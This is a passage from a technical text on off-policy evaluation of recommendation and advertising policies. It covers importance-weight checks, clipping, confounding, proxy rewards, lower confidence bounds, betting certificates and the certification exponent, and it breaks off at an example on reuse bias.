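When some weights are enormous, even a very long log may not be enough. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) released over 100 million records from the advertising company Criteo, whose system filled banners with randomly drawn products. Although the system had full support and recorded its propensities carefully, the mean weight for a policy that fills five-product banners uniformly at random was only 0.37, with a 99% interval of about 0.26 to 0.49. Some logged banners had propensities below one in a trillion, and the log was far too short to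 contain a representative number of them. IPS and SNIPS disagreed about whether this policy was better than the logging policy. A low mean weight is thus good evidence that the IPS estimate is unreliable, but it does not identify the cause.

A mean weight close to 1 is weak evidence that the estimate is right. London and Joachims point out that a learned policy very similar to the logging policy has weights near 1 on every record, whatever is wrong with the data. The check is more informative on policies that differ from the logging policy, so their tests do not use the learned policy. Overcounting in some contexts can also cancel undercounting in others. If c is 1.8 in half the contexts and 0.2 in the rest, the mean weight is exactly 1, but the estimate mostly reflects the first half.

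### Clipping large weights

Analysts often reduce noise by clipping, which replaces every weight above a limit M with M. This deliberately undercounts the rare actions. The expected change in the estimate is

−E[max(w − M, 0) · r],

so clipping lowers the estimate when rewards are zero or positive and raises it when they are zero or negative. The logged average stays the same, because its records all have weight 1. With M = 50 in the two-action example, each B record counts 50 instead of 100. The estimated value of the learned policy settles at 0.075 and the gain at −38%, when the truth is +25%. In the −1/0 coding the clipped value is −0.425, far above the true −0.85, and the learned policy appears better by 0.45 instead of 0.03.

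If rewards are zero or positive and the other assumptions hold, clipping can hide a real improvement but cannot create a false one on average. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023) rely on this to derive guarantees for clipped estimates in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*. They use costs between −1 and 0, where lower is better, so clipping moves the estimated cost up toward zero and makes the learned policy look worse. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards before weighting removes this protection, because some shifted rewards are then positive and others negative, and the direction of the error depends on unknown average rewards.

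In *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) accept some bias to reduce variance, and choose the weight limit that minimises the mean squared error. Their estimator is a form of the doubly robust estimate that uses only the reward model wherever the importance weight would exceed the limit, so the direction of its error depends on whether the model overestimates or underestimates the reward in those cases.

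Whether clipping is worth the bias it adds depends on the weights. Clipping did not help in Li's main benchmark, where weights could reach 50. When Li lowered the smallest allowed propensity to 0.005, so that weights could reach 200, clipping reduced the median relative error of IPS from 11.1% to 9.0%. More data does not remove the bias while the limit stays in place, so a limit that suits a short log is too strict for a long one. An analyst should also compute the mean weight before clipping, since clipping pushes it below 1 even when the log has no faults.

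### Wrong propensities

If the recorded propensity is too high, the importance weight is too small and the estimate undercounts the action; a propensity that is too low has the opposite effect. For rare actions, even a tiny absolute error can change the estimated gain substantially. Suppose the logging policy plays B 1% of the time but the log records 1.25%. The weight is then 80 instead of 100, and the estimated value converges to 0.12, the same as the logging policy's value, so the true 25% gain disappears. If the log records 0.8%, the estimated gain is 56%.

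In a long log, the mean weight would reveal both mistakes, because it would be 0.8 or 1.25 rather than 1. Errors in estimated propensities are harder to find, because a model that is right on average can still be too high in some contexts and too low in others. Li measured the effect of these errors by replacing known propensities in logs with estimates. The share of test cases in which IPS typically missed by more than 10% rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the model used. This was the largest deterioration in the benchmark.

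A more flexible propensity model did not solve the problem. Li tried gradient-boosted trees, a logistic regression and a single overall treatment rate. The trees hurt IPS the most because they produced some very small propensities and therefore large weights. Li describes the benchmark as a hard case, since the simulated logger followed a complicated score that the models could barely recover. The best estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the true propensities. A simpler logger's propensities would be easier to estimate.

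Wrong propensities also made effective sample size a less reliable warning. The lower value identified the riskier of two cases 84% of the time with the trees, about as often as with exact propensities, but only 54% of the time with the logistic regression and 5% with the single overall rate, where the warning was almost always backwards. When every propensity is nearly the same, effective sample size mostly measures how often the logged action matches the learned policy's choice. In Li's data, matches were most frequent where the true propensities were most extreme, so the riskiest cases had the highest effective sample sizes.

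The doubly robust estimate hardly changed in the same test. Its typical error was 3.7% with exact propensities and between 3.6% and 4.2% with estimated ones. The reason is visible in its lasting error,

E[Σₐ π(a | x) · (c(x, a) − 1) · (r*(x, a) − r̂(x, a))].

The last factor is the whole reward r* for IPS, but here it is only the error of the reward model r̂. A decent reward model therefore shrinks the effect of wrong propensities, and a perfect one removes it. If the reward and propensity models are both poor in the same contexts, the error can still be large, in either direction.

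A balance check can detect weighting errors that cancel out in the mean weight. *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026) applies one to advertising data with estimated propensities. For each advertisement, the study weights the users who saw the ad and compares their average characteristics with those of all eligible users. It accepts a difference of less than 0.2 standard deviations for each characteristic. The check can only cover characteristics recorded in the log.

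### Hidden causes of both action and reward

When an unrecorded factor affects both the action and the reward, the estimated probability of an action (its propensity) can be wrong for each person even if it is exactly right on average for everyone with the same recorded context.

Suppose users belong to two equally large groups that the log does not record. Action A earns a reward 12% of the time in both groups. Action B earns one 18% of the time in the first group and 4% in the second, so its true value is 0.11, and always playing B would be about 9% worse than the logging policy. The log comes from a human editor who could tell the groups apart and chose B for 1.8% of the first group and 0.2% of the second. An analyst who sees only that B makes up 1% of the log gives each B record a weight of 100. Nine in ten of these records come from the first group, so as the log grows, the estimated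 value of always playing B converges to 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.166, a 38% gain over the logging policy.

The mean weight is exactly 1 in this example because the factors of 1.8 and 0.2 cancel out, so checking the mean does not reveal them. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, prove that the expected mean weight is 1 for every learned policy when an analyst estimates propensities by counting actions and ignores the hidden cause. SNIPS then has the same bias as IPS.

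Another simulation involved a choice between a niche item and a popular one. The niche item pleases everyone in one group of users and no one in the other, while the popular item pleases 70% of all users. The logging policy uses group membership and usually gives each user the better item. If the groups are equally large and the policy gives the worse item one time in ten, 90% of the niche item's recipients like it. Its estimated value is then 0.9, although its true value across all users is 0.5 and the popular item's is 0.7. Even with two million records, IPS with estimated propensities chose the wrong item unless the logging policy's choices were close to random.

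The direction of the error depends on how the old decisions were made. If people or systems used an action when they had unrecorded reasons to expect success, the estimate for that action is too high. If they reserved it for difficult cases, as the doctors in the kidney-stone data did with surgery, the estimate is too low. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, mention that doctors withdraw treatment from patients who are moving to comfort care, and that a policy learned from records that omit this reason may recommend withdrawal in unsafe situations.

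No test on the log can rule out a hidden cause, but an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to find how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. As Steier describes it, the analyst sets a limit on the influence of hidden factors and computes the range of policy values that remain possible. Suppose that in the original example, hidden factors could make the true probability of B differ from the recorded 1% by a factor of up to 1.25 for any user. The correct weights then lie between 80 and 125, and an estimated value of 0.15 could correspond to a true value from 0.12 to 0.1875. The gain could be anywhere from about zero to 56%. If the hidden influence were slightly stronger, the learned policy could be worse than the logging policy. The analyst cannot get the limit from the log, and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) notes that it has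 to come from domain knowledge.

Active randomisation still removes the problem, provided that the probabilities depend only on recorded information and nothing changes the drawn actions afterwards.

### Contexts that change after the log ends

An estimate can be correct for the period of the log and wrong for the period of deployment. Suppose B earns a reward 25% of the time among new users and 5% among returning users, while A earns one 12% of the time in both groups. If half the logged users are new, always playing B is worth 0.15, a gain of 25% over A. If only 30% are new after deployment, it is worth 0.11, a loss of about 8%. If the share of new users had risen instead, the estimate would have been too low. The error would be smaller for a policy whose advantage over A differed less between the two groups.

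Liao and colleagues note that patients in a clinical trial may differ from those who later receive the treatment, and that prices or stock levels chosen in one region may work differently in another. The mean weight cannot detect such differences because it uses only the log.

If only the mix of contexts changes and the log records the relevant features, an analyst can correct the estimate by multiplying each record's weight by its group's share of future users divided by that group's share of the log. In the example, this factor is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 for new users and 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 for returning ones. Every group in the future mix must also appear in the log. The correction assumes that users in the same group respond as they did before. If people begin to ignore B after seeing it every day, a log in which B was rare contains no record of that reaction, and the estimate will be too high.

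### Rewards that measure the wrong outcome

The gain measures the logged reward, which may be only a proxy for what the organisation wants. Suppose the reward in the two-action example is a click, but the organisation wants purchases. If 3% of clicks on A and 2% of clicks on B lead to a purchase, A produces 36 purchases per 10,000 users and B produces 30. Compared with always playing A, always playing B raises clicks by 25% and lowers purchases by about 17%. The assumptions of the reweighting identity can all hold here, and a longer log would still only make the estimate of the gain in clicks more precise.

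*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which covers systems that decide when to step in and help a user, describes a similar problem. Even when a model predicts very well which tasks are about to fail, acting on its predictions can reduce the share of tasks that succeed, because an intervention may rescue a failing task but may also ruin one that would have succeeded. Accuracy at predicting failure is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the final outcome. The paper also requires the outcome to be defined the same way throughout the log. Records are not comparable if a site starts counting accidental taps as clicks halfway through, or if purchases take two weeks to appear and the last two weeks are included.

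A stand-in reward could err in either direction, but learning tends to make the error favour the new policy. Training a policy to raise clicks favours actions that attract clicks, including those that don't lead to sales. Importance weights do not depend on the reward, so if the log also records purchases, the analyst can reuse the weights to estimate the gain in purchases. That estimate measures the outcome that matters, though it will usually be noisier because purchases are rarer than clicks.

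## Lower confidence bounds and how much data a certificate needs

A positive estimate can be due to chance, even when support holds, the propensities are exact and the reward measures the right outcome. A certificate therefore subtracts a margin from the estimate to get a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true gain with probability at most δ. It approves the learned policy only if this bound is above zero. If the learned policy is no better than the logging policy, its true gain is zero or less, so the certificate approves it with probability at most δ.

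This argument applies to a policy fixed before the log was read. A policy trained on the same records needs either fresh records or a bound that holds for all candidate policies at once. The bounds below are for the difference between the two policies' values, which equals the expected value of (w − 1)r and has the same sign as the relative gain.

### Three bounds on the running example

In the two-action example, (w − 1)r is −1 for a rewarded A record, 99 for a rewarded B record and 0 for any record without a reward. The first value has probability 0.1188 and the second 0.0015, which gives a mean of 0.0297 and a standard deviation of 3.85. Let D be the estimated difference, s the standard deviation computed from the log, and b the width of the range of possible values, here 100. Three common lower bounds are:

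Normal approximation, for δ = 0.05: D − 1.645 · s / √n

Empirical Bernstein: D − s · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Hoeffding: D − b · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With D = 0.0297 and s = 3.85, the number of records each bound needs is the n at which that bound reaches zero. About half of all logs of that length lead to approval.

Under the normal approximation, √n = 1.645 × 3.85 / 0.0297 ≈ 213, so n is about 45,000. For an 80% chance of approval, the true difference must be 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors above zero, which raises √n to 322 and n to about 104,000.

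For the empirical Bernstein bound, ln(2/0.05) is 3.69, and the condition becomes 0.0297n = 10.46√n + 861. This gives √n ≈ 421, so n is about 177,000 records. For the Hoeffding bound, √n = 100 × 1.224 / 0.0297 ≈ 4,121, so n is about 17 million records.

The table also gives the bounds for one log of 1,000 records, in which 118 A records and two B records earned a reward. The estimated difference for this log is +0.08, a relative gain of about 66%.

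| Bound at 95% | Lower bound for the log of 1,000 | Records for an even chance of approval | Records for an 80% chance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.15 | 45,000 | 104,000 | Approximate |
| Empirical Bernstein | −1.16 | 177,000 | 267,000 | Exact |
| Hoeffding | −3.79 | 17.0 million | 17.9 million | Exact |

For the short log, none of the three lower bounds rules anything out, because even a policy that never earned a reward would be only about 0.12 worse than the logging policy.

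Hoeffding's bound is so wide because it uses only the range. It must allow for a variance of up to b²/4 = 2,500, but the actual variance is 14.8. Empirical Bernstein uses the variance estimated from the logged data, and the range appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/n. At 177,000 records, that term contributes 0.005 of the total margin of 0.030. Both bounds hold at every sample size, provided that the records are independent and the analyst knows the largest possible weight.

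The normal approximation is reliable only in long logs, and in short ones the direction of its error depends on how the reward is coded. Suppose B, like A, earned a reward 12% of the time, so the learned policy is no improvement. With 1,000 records and the usual 0/1 coding of clicks, the policy still passes under the normal bound in about 0.7% of logs, well below the permitted 5%. With the −1/0 coding of the previous section, it passes in about 12% of logs. Under 0/1 coding, overestimates come from extra rewarded B records, which also raise the computed standard error. Under −1/0 coding, they come from a shortage of unrewarded B records, which lowers the standard error just when it should be large.

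*Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro) reports that two-sided normal intervals miss the true value too often when there are few records relative to the largest weight. With 0/1 rewards, the main problem is that the upper end is too low. If a log has no rewarded B record, for instance, B's interval contains only zero. The paper's alternative interval contains the policy's value under every distribution of weights and rewards that has an average weight of 1 and doesn't make the log too improbable. Its guarantee is also only approximate, but it erred on the cautious side in the paper's tests. In the example, a one-sided version would have an even chance of approval after about 34,000 records.

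### High-confidence policy improvement

Using such bounds to decide whether to deploy a policy goes back to two 2015 papers, both motivated by digital marketing at Adobe. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) looked for a lower bound on the value of a policy that makes a sequence of decisions. The importance weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps, so its range can be very large. In their test problem, an underpowered car has to get up a hill in 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, but the largest among 100,000 logged sequences was about 316.

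Their solution was to cap every weighted return at a threshold c before applying the empirical Bernstein bound. Like clipping, this can only lower the expected value of non-negative returns, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. The range in the formula then falls from billions to c. The threshold must not depend on the records that enter the bound, so they chose it with a twentieth of the data. On the 100,000 sequences, whose average weighted return was 0.191, the 95% lower bounds were:

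| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality (uses the largest observed value) | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein without a cap | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Capping the weights helps when the largest possible weights are far above those that contribute much to the estimate. It would not help in the two-action example, where all the rewarded B records have the same weight, so a cap below 100 shrinks the estimate as much as it shrinks the range.

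*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same three authors, turned the bound into a decision rule. The user chooses a baseline performance and an error probability δ. The algorithm picks a candidate policy using one part of the data, uses the rest to compute a lower bound on its performance, and returns the policy only if the bound reaches the baseline. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". In the paper's experiments, the baseline was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, so the guarantee applies to that estimate rather than to the policy's true value. The two are close when the log is long. After 45,000 records in the two-action example, the standard error of the logged average is about 0.0015, compared with 0.018 for the estimate of the learned policy's value.

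Thomas and colleagues called the algorithm "safe" with the capped bound and "semi-safe" with an approximate bound from either a t-test or a bootstrap, which estimates the spread by resampling the log. The capped bound is exact but needed more data. With it, the algorithm could improve the policy on the car problem using 900 sequences, while a version that collects data as it improves the policy needed as few as 50 with the bootstrap. With δ set to 5%, all versions, including those with approximate bounds, returned a policy below the baseline in fewer than 0.6% of cases on the car problem and never on the other two problems.

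In a separate test on artificial right-skewed data, with 100,000 trials and a permitted error rate of 5%, the exact lower bound never exceeded the true value. The t-test bound exceeded it less than 5% of the time in small samples and closer to 5% as the sample grew, while the bootstrap bound did so about 5% of the time at every sample size. An analyst who uses the exact bound at 5% is therefore often requiring far stronger evidence than 5% suggests.

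### Bounds designed for one tail

A certificate only has to guard against overestimates of the learned policy's value, because an underestimate cannot lead to a bad policy being approved, though it may lead to a good one being rejected. When rewards are non-negative, overestimates can also be much larger than underestimates, since the IPS estimate can be many times too high but cannot fall below zero. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, conclude that nobody should use two-sided inequalities for importance-weighted estimates of positive rewards.

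The implicit-exploration estimator adds a small constant γ to every propensity, replacing π/μ with π/(μ + γ). This lowers the estimate, most of all for actions the logging policy rarely takes. For a single policy, the estimate exceeds the true value by more than ln(1/δ)/(2γn) with probability at most δ. This bound doesn't depend on the largest weight, and it holds however small the propensities are. The bound on how far the estimate can fall below the true value has an extra term for the bias, but that term affects only how often the certificate approves a good policy.

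With γ = 0.001 in the example, a B record has a weight of 1/0.011 ≈ 91 instead of 100, and the estimated value converges to 0.136. The lower bound has an even chance of exceeding the logging policy's value of 0.1203 after about 93,000 records, roughly half as many as the empirical Bernstein bound needs.

Logarithmic smoothing shrinks large terms more gradually. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, derived a family of bounds for estimators that shrink the weighted rewards and looked for the member with the tightest bound. Written for rewards instead of costs, the result is

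(1/n) Σ (1/λ) · ln(1 + λwᵢrᵢ).

When λwr is small, the logarithm is almost equal to λwr, so ordinary records keep nearly their full value. Large terms grow only logarithmically. As λ approaches zero, the estimate approaches plain IPS. For any positive λ, the variance is at most 1/(λn), even when IPS has infinite variance. Subtracting ln(1/δ)/(λn) from the estimate gives a lower bound on the policy's value that holds with probability at least 1 − δ at every sample size.

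With λ = 0.0025, a rewarded B record counts as 89 instead of 100, and the lower bound has an even chance of exceeding 0.1203 after about 88,000 records. The analyst must choose λ before seeing the data, and a poor choice increases the number of records needed. Halving λ increases it to about 114,000, and doubling λ increases it to almost 450,000 because the smoothing then removes most of the true difference. Sakhi and colleagues give a formula for a good λ, but it contains the mean squared weighted reward, which the analyst has to guess or estimate from other data.

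These two record counts are calculated as if the logging policy's value were known. A strict certificate would also account for the small error in the logged average, or directly bound the difference between the two policies' values, as betting certificates can.

### Bounds that allow a check after every record

All the bounds so far assume that the analyst chose n in advance. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, warn that an analyst using such a bound cannot stop as soon as the result looks good. A team that recomputes a 95% bound every week and approves the policy the first time the bound is positive gives a bad policy many chances to pass.

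The same arithmetic applies to repeated rounds of policy improvement. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 at 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

Betting certificates avoid the problem within a single test. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each record that the learned policy is better. The stake λ may depend on earlier records but not on the current one. Each record multiplies the gambler's wealth by

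1 + λ(w − 1)r,

where λ is small enough that wealth never becomes negative. If the learned policy is no better, (w − 1)r has an expected value of zero or less, and the gambler cannot expect to gain. Ville's inequality, a standard result on such games, then limits the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. The analyst can check after every record and approve the policy once wealth reaches 20, if δ is 0.05.

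In the example, the best fixed stake is about 0.0025. A rewarded A record then reduces the gambler's current wealth by 0.25%, and a rewarded B record increases it by about 25%. The log of 1,000 records with an estimated gain of 66% has 118 rewarded A records and two rewarded B records, so wealth ends at 1.16. Wealth typically grows by about 3.5% per 1,000 records, so it reaches 20 after roughly 87,000 records. This gives an exact certificate for the difference between the policies with about half the records that empirical Bernstein needs.

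The tightest form of the logarithmic smoothing bound of Sakhi and colleagues is exactly what a gambler obtains by betting a constant stake on wr against a fixed baseline, so choosing λ poses the same difficulty as choosing the stake.

Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, avoid having to choose a stake by spreading the initial money over all possible constant stakes. The final wealth is at least that of the best constant stake in hindsight divided by √(π(n + 1)), where π is the number 3.14. They prove that the lower bound's margin below the true value adapts to the variance of the weighted rewards without tuning. In the example, their guarantee ensures an even chance of approval only at about 290,000 records, compared with 88,000 for a well-chosen constant stake on the same weighted rewards. A gambler who has a reasonable guess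 at the reward rates from an earlier experiment does better to use it. A wrong guess increases the number of records needed, but the certificate remains sound.

### The certification exponent

Each of these improvements reduces the number of records needed. Wang describes the limit of this reduction with a single number for each problem, the certification exponent K*. It measures how much the average record distinguishes the true environment from the most similar one in which the learned policy does not improve on the logging policy.

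Let P be the distribution of log records in the true environment and Q their distribution in some other environment with the same logging probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln(P/Q) over records drawn from P. It is the average amount of evidence one record provides against Q when P is true. The exponent is the smallest such divergence:

K* = min KL(P‖Q), over all Q in which the learned policy's value is at most the logging policy's.

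The alternatives may change how users respond to any action, including actions that never appear in the log, but they must keep the logging policy's action probabilities fixed because the analyst knows them.

In the two-action example, an alternative environment has a reward probability a for action A and b for action B, and always playing B is no improvement when b ≤ a. The divergence is

0.99 · kl(0.12, a) + 0.01 · kl(0.15, b),

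where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The minimum is at a = b = 0.1203, the logged average, so the hardest alternative to exclude is one in which the two actions are equally good and the log has the same click rate. There kl(0.15, 0.1203) is about 0.0039. The B records contribute a hundredth of that, the A records contribute almost nothing, and K* is about 0.0000395.

Wang proves that every sound certifier needs at least log(1/δ)/K* records on average before it approves a policy that is better. Roughly, this is because n records provide about nK* of evidence against the closest bad alternative, and keeping the probability of a false approval below δ requires at least log(1/δ) of evidence. In the example, the lower bound is 2.996 / 0.0000395, or about 76,000 records, at δ = 0.05 and about 117,000 at δ = 0.01.

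This is consistent with the figure of 45,000 for the normal approximation, because 76,000 is the average number of records needed by a rule that continues until it approves the policy, while 45,000 is a fixed log length at which half of all logs do not lead to approval. For a fixed length, the minimums from Wang's theorem are lower, at about 21,000 records for an even chance of approval and 48,000 for an 80% chance.

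The theorem also implies that approving a policy on fewer records raises the minimum chance of a wrong approval. Any rule that approves a policy after an average of T records in the true environment will approve one in the closest bad environment with probability at least exp(−T·K*). In the example, a rule that approves always playing B after an average of 20,000 records has at least a 45% chance of approving it when B is no better than A.

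The limit depends heavily on overlap. With the same reward rates and δ = 0.05, it changes as follows:

| How often the logging policy plays B | Smallest average number of records |
|---|---|
| Half the time | 3,100 |
| 1 in 10 | 8,400 |
| 1 in 100 | 76,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 752,000 |

For rare actions, the number of records needed is roughly proportional to the importance weight. Bourigault and Bourigault prove a similar result for the related problem of certifying that a policy keeps the share of bad outcomes below a limit. For a family of problems with rare actions, they show that some method succeeds with a number of records proportional to the largest weight, and that no method can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. In both settings, the number of records needed also grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin, so certifying a gain half as large takes about four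 times as many records.

K* depends on the true reward rates, so an analyst cannot compute it exactly in advance. The analyst can still estimate it for planning by assuming values for those rates, as a medical researcher assumes an effect size to decide how many patients a trial needs.

### Why a better estimator cannot raise the limit

An additive baseline or a reward model with exact propensities adds a correction to each record's (w − 1)r, and this correction has an expected value of zero in every environment with the known logging probabilities. It therefore doesn't change the set of environments in which the learned policy is no improvement, or K*, the smallest divergence to that set. The lower limit applies to every sound rule, whatever the rule computes from the log, so a better estimator can bring a certificate closer to the limit but can't change the limit itself.

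The distance to the limit can still matter. Under the normal approximation, the best additive baseline lowers the number of records needed in the example from 45,000 to about 39,000 for an even chance, and from 104,000 to 88,000 for an 80% chance. Wang explains such gains in terms of betting. A correction is a side bet on which action the logging policy will take, at odds the analyst knows to be fair. It earns nothing on average, but it can offset losses on the main bet and so allow a larger stake.

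The best gambler in the example combines both kinds of bet. A rewarded B record still adds about 25% to wealth, but an unrewarded one now reduces it by 3.4%. In return, every A record adds 0.03%, and the stake on the main bet can be 14% larger. The expected waiting time falls from about 87,000 records to the limit of 76,000. Betting on (w − 1)r alone is slower because that quantity is zero for every unrewarded record, so it doesn't show how many B records went unrewarded.

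Bourigault and Bourigault found a much larger version of this loss. Suppose a team wants to keep 99% of requests within a budget and stores only the weighted indicators of requests that stayed within it. The team can no longer tell from the log which action caused each failure. In the family of problems they study, the team then needs on the order of 99 times as many records, whatever method it uses to process the stored data. Keeping a count of how often each action occurred brings the number of records needed back to its original level. For contextual policies, they recommend storing the sum of the weights and the sum of the squared weights.

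Extra assumptions can raise the exponent because they exclude some of the bad alternatives. Wang tested this on a task in which a cue appears at the start and the decision that earns the reward comes after some irrelevant steps. Assuming that the actions in between have no effect multiplied the exponent by 2.4 with one such step and by 13 with three. In the closest bad environment, where the assumption was false, the certifier that relied on it approved the policy in every run. In a one-step problem, an analyst who assumes that B works equally well for all users takes the same kind of risk.

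The normal approximation can fail in a similar way. It uses the squared difference between the policies divided by twice the smallest variance that corrections can achieve, and K* approaches this ratio when the difference is very small. In the example the ratio is 0.000035, about 11% below K*. Across 189 randomly generated multi-step problems, however, K* ranged from 0.014 to 19.4 times the approximation and was below it in 47% of cases. In those cases, a certificate based on the normal approximation implies a speed that no sound rule can reach when δ is small.

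### When certification is impossible, slow or immediate

Wang distinguishes three regimes according to the value of K*.

If K* is zero, no amount of data helps. With full support, this happens exactly when the learned policy is no better than the logging policy.

If K* is positive and finite, certification takes a finite number of records on average, and that number grows in proportion to log(1/δ). With full support, K* is positive and finite for a better policy exactly when that policy would be strictly worse than the logging policy in some possible environment. This holds in the two-action example because we can't rule out in advance that B earns less than A.

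If K* is infinite, a single record can be enough, but this requires knowing in advance that the new policy cannot be worse than the logging policy. Suppose the reward for A can only be 0 or 0.5 and the reward for B only 0.5 or 1. Then always playing B is never worse than the logging policy, and the two are equal only if every reward is exactly 0.5. One record with a reward of 0 for A or 1 for B proves that B is better. The expected number of records needed is 1 divided by the probability of such a record, and does not depend on δ. Such prior knowledge will be rare in web applications, since any action may fail to get a click.

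Missing support can move a better policy from the second regime to the first, because a sound certifier must allow for unlogged actions having the worst possible reward. Wang proves that certification is possible only if the learned policy still beats the logging policy when every unlogged action it would take is assigned that reward. If it does, certification proceeds as if those rewards were the true ones.

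The earlier variant, in which a rule forbids B in 30% of contexts, fails this condition. If B earned no reward in the forbidden contexts, always playing B would be worth less than the logging policy. The log can't rule this out, so no sound method can certify always playing B from that log, although its true gain is 25%. Certification becomes possible only if B earns a reward more than about 17.2% of the time, which corresponds to a true gain above 43%. Among 40 random problems with missing actions, Wang found 26 that could not be certified, although the learned policy was better than the logging policy in 18 of them.

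IPS counts actions the logging policy never takes as earning zero. If zero is the lowest possible reward, a lower bound built on IPS therefore stays valid even when the learned policy takes such actions, and Thomas and colleagues show the same for their capped bound. A bound that uses a reward model to assign those actions higher rewards loses this guarantee.

A team can also change the policy instead of the method. A policy that plays B only where the logging policy sometimes does, and copies the logging policy elsewhere, has a true gain of about 17% in this variant. This gives up part of the possible gain, but the log can be used to certify the policy, which takes at least about 108,000 records on average at δ = 0.05.

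### Measured stopping times

Wang's certifier starts with no knowledge of the environment, estimates the best combination of bets from the records so far, and updates the estimate as the log grows. Its average waiting time approaches the limit of log(1/δ)/K* as δ becomes small. At practical values of δ, it needs more records than this because it must also learn the bets.

Wang measured how many records approval takes in simulations with δ = 0.001. Two of the test problems have only one decision per record. In both, a cue appears 10% of the time, and the learned policy takes a risky action when it sees the cue and a safe one otherwise. The risky action always earns a reward after the cue and never without it, while the safe action earns one 80% of the time. After the cue, the logging policy takes the risky action 20% of the time in one version and 2% in the other. The table shows the median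 number of records before approval over 100 runs, with two multi-step problems for comparison. A dash means that the policy had not been approved in the median run after 60 times the lower limit.

| Problem | Lower limit on the average | Wang's certifier | Betting on (w − 1)r alone | Logarithmic smoothing | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, risky action 20% | 25 | 31 | 52 | 1,024 | 512 |
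| One decision, risky action 2% | 34 | 49 | 52 | 1,024 | – |
| Two irrelevant steps before the decision, risky action 20% | 151 | 200 | 442 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Random two-step problem | 2,349 | 3,647 | 8,474 | – | 32,768 |

These numbers are small because the problems are easy. K* is 0.276 in the first row, about 7,000 times its value in the two-action example. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the last two methods, since Wang checked them only at sample sizes that doubled each time and divided δ among the checks. Their figures are therefore powers of two, and a single check at a well-chosen size would have needed fewer records. Even so, they needed far more than twice as many records as the betting methods.

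On 24 further random problems, Wang's certifier had a median stopping time between 1.17 and 1.64 times the limit. Betting on (w − 1)r alone typically took almost twice as long to stop as Wang's certifier and never stopped sooner. Methods that bet on a doubly robust estimate occasionally stopped sooner, by at most 7% on these problems, but often took several times as long. Betting on (w − 1)r alone is still a reasonable choice when the analyst wants something easy to compute. On the problems with a cue, it took a fraction of a second per run, compared with one or two seconds for Wang's certifier.

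Wang tested soundness by running the certifiers in the closest bad environments of 21 problems for 1,000 records each. With δ = 0.05, the full certifier wrongly certified the policy in 2.5% of runs and the simple bet in 1.8%. Logarithmic smoothing and empirical Bernstein never did, which is consistent with their long waiting times.

The full certifier has to list every combination of context, action and outcome, which is practical only up to a few thousand combinations. For larger problems, Wang gives a version that needs only a limit on the importance weights. On a memory task with four possible cues and five irrelevant steps, this version needed a median of 2,462 episodes when the learned policy's advantage was 0.05 and 14,858 when it was 0.02. That is about six times as many, as the inverse-square rule predicts.

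Longer sequences are harder to certify because an episode is informative only when the logging policy happens to take the learned policy's action at every step. If the logging policy chooses uniformly between two actions at each of ten steps, that happens in at most one episode in 1,024. In Wang's memory task, each additional step roughly doubled the minimum number of episodes. With a one-step policy, the logging policy has to match only one action, and a team can make matches more frequent by adding randomness to the logging policy before collecting the next log.

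## Checking a policy on the log it was learned from

The bounds in the previous section apply to a policy that someone fixed before reading the log. For each such policy, a 95% lower bound is too high in at most 5% of logs, but those logs differ between policies. A learning algorithm searches for a policy that scores well on the one log it has, so it tends to find a policy that looks better on that log than it is. Li calls the resulting overestimate reuse bias. It is a case of the optimizer's curse, a term from decision analysis for the way the option with the highest estimate tends to fall short of that estimate.

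Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*, locate the problem in the order of two conditions. The bounds for a fixed policy have the form

for every π: P(the bound holds for π) ≥ 1 − δ,

but a policy learned from the log needs

P(the bound holds for every π at once) ≥ 1 − δ.

### Twenty candidates with no real gain

Suppose the logging policy plays action A 80% of the time and each of 20 alternatives, B1 to B20, 1% of the time. Every action earns a reward 12% of the time. Each of 20 candidate policies always plays one of the alternatives, so all of them have a true gain of zero.

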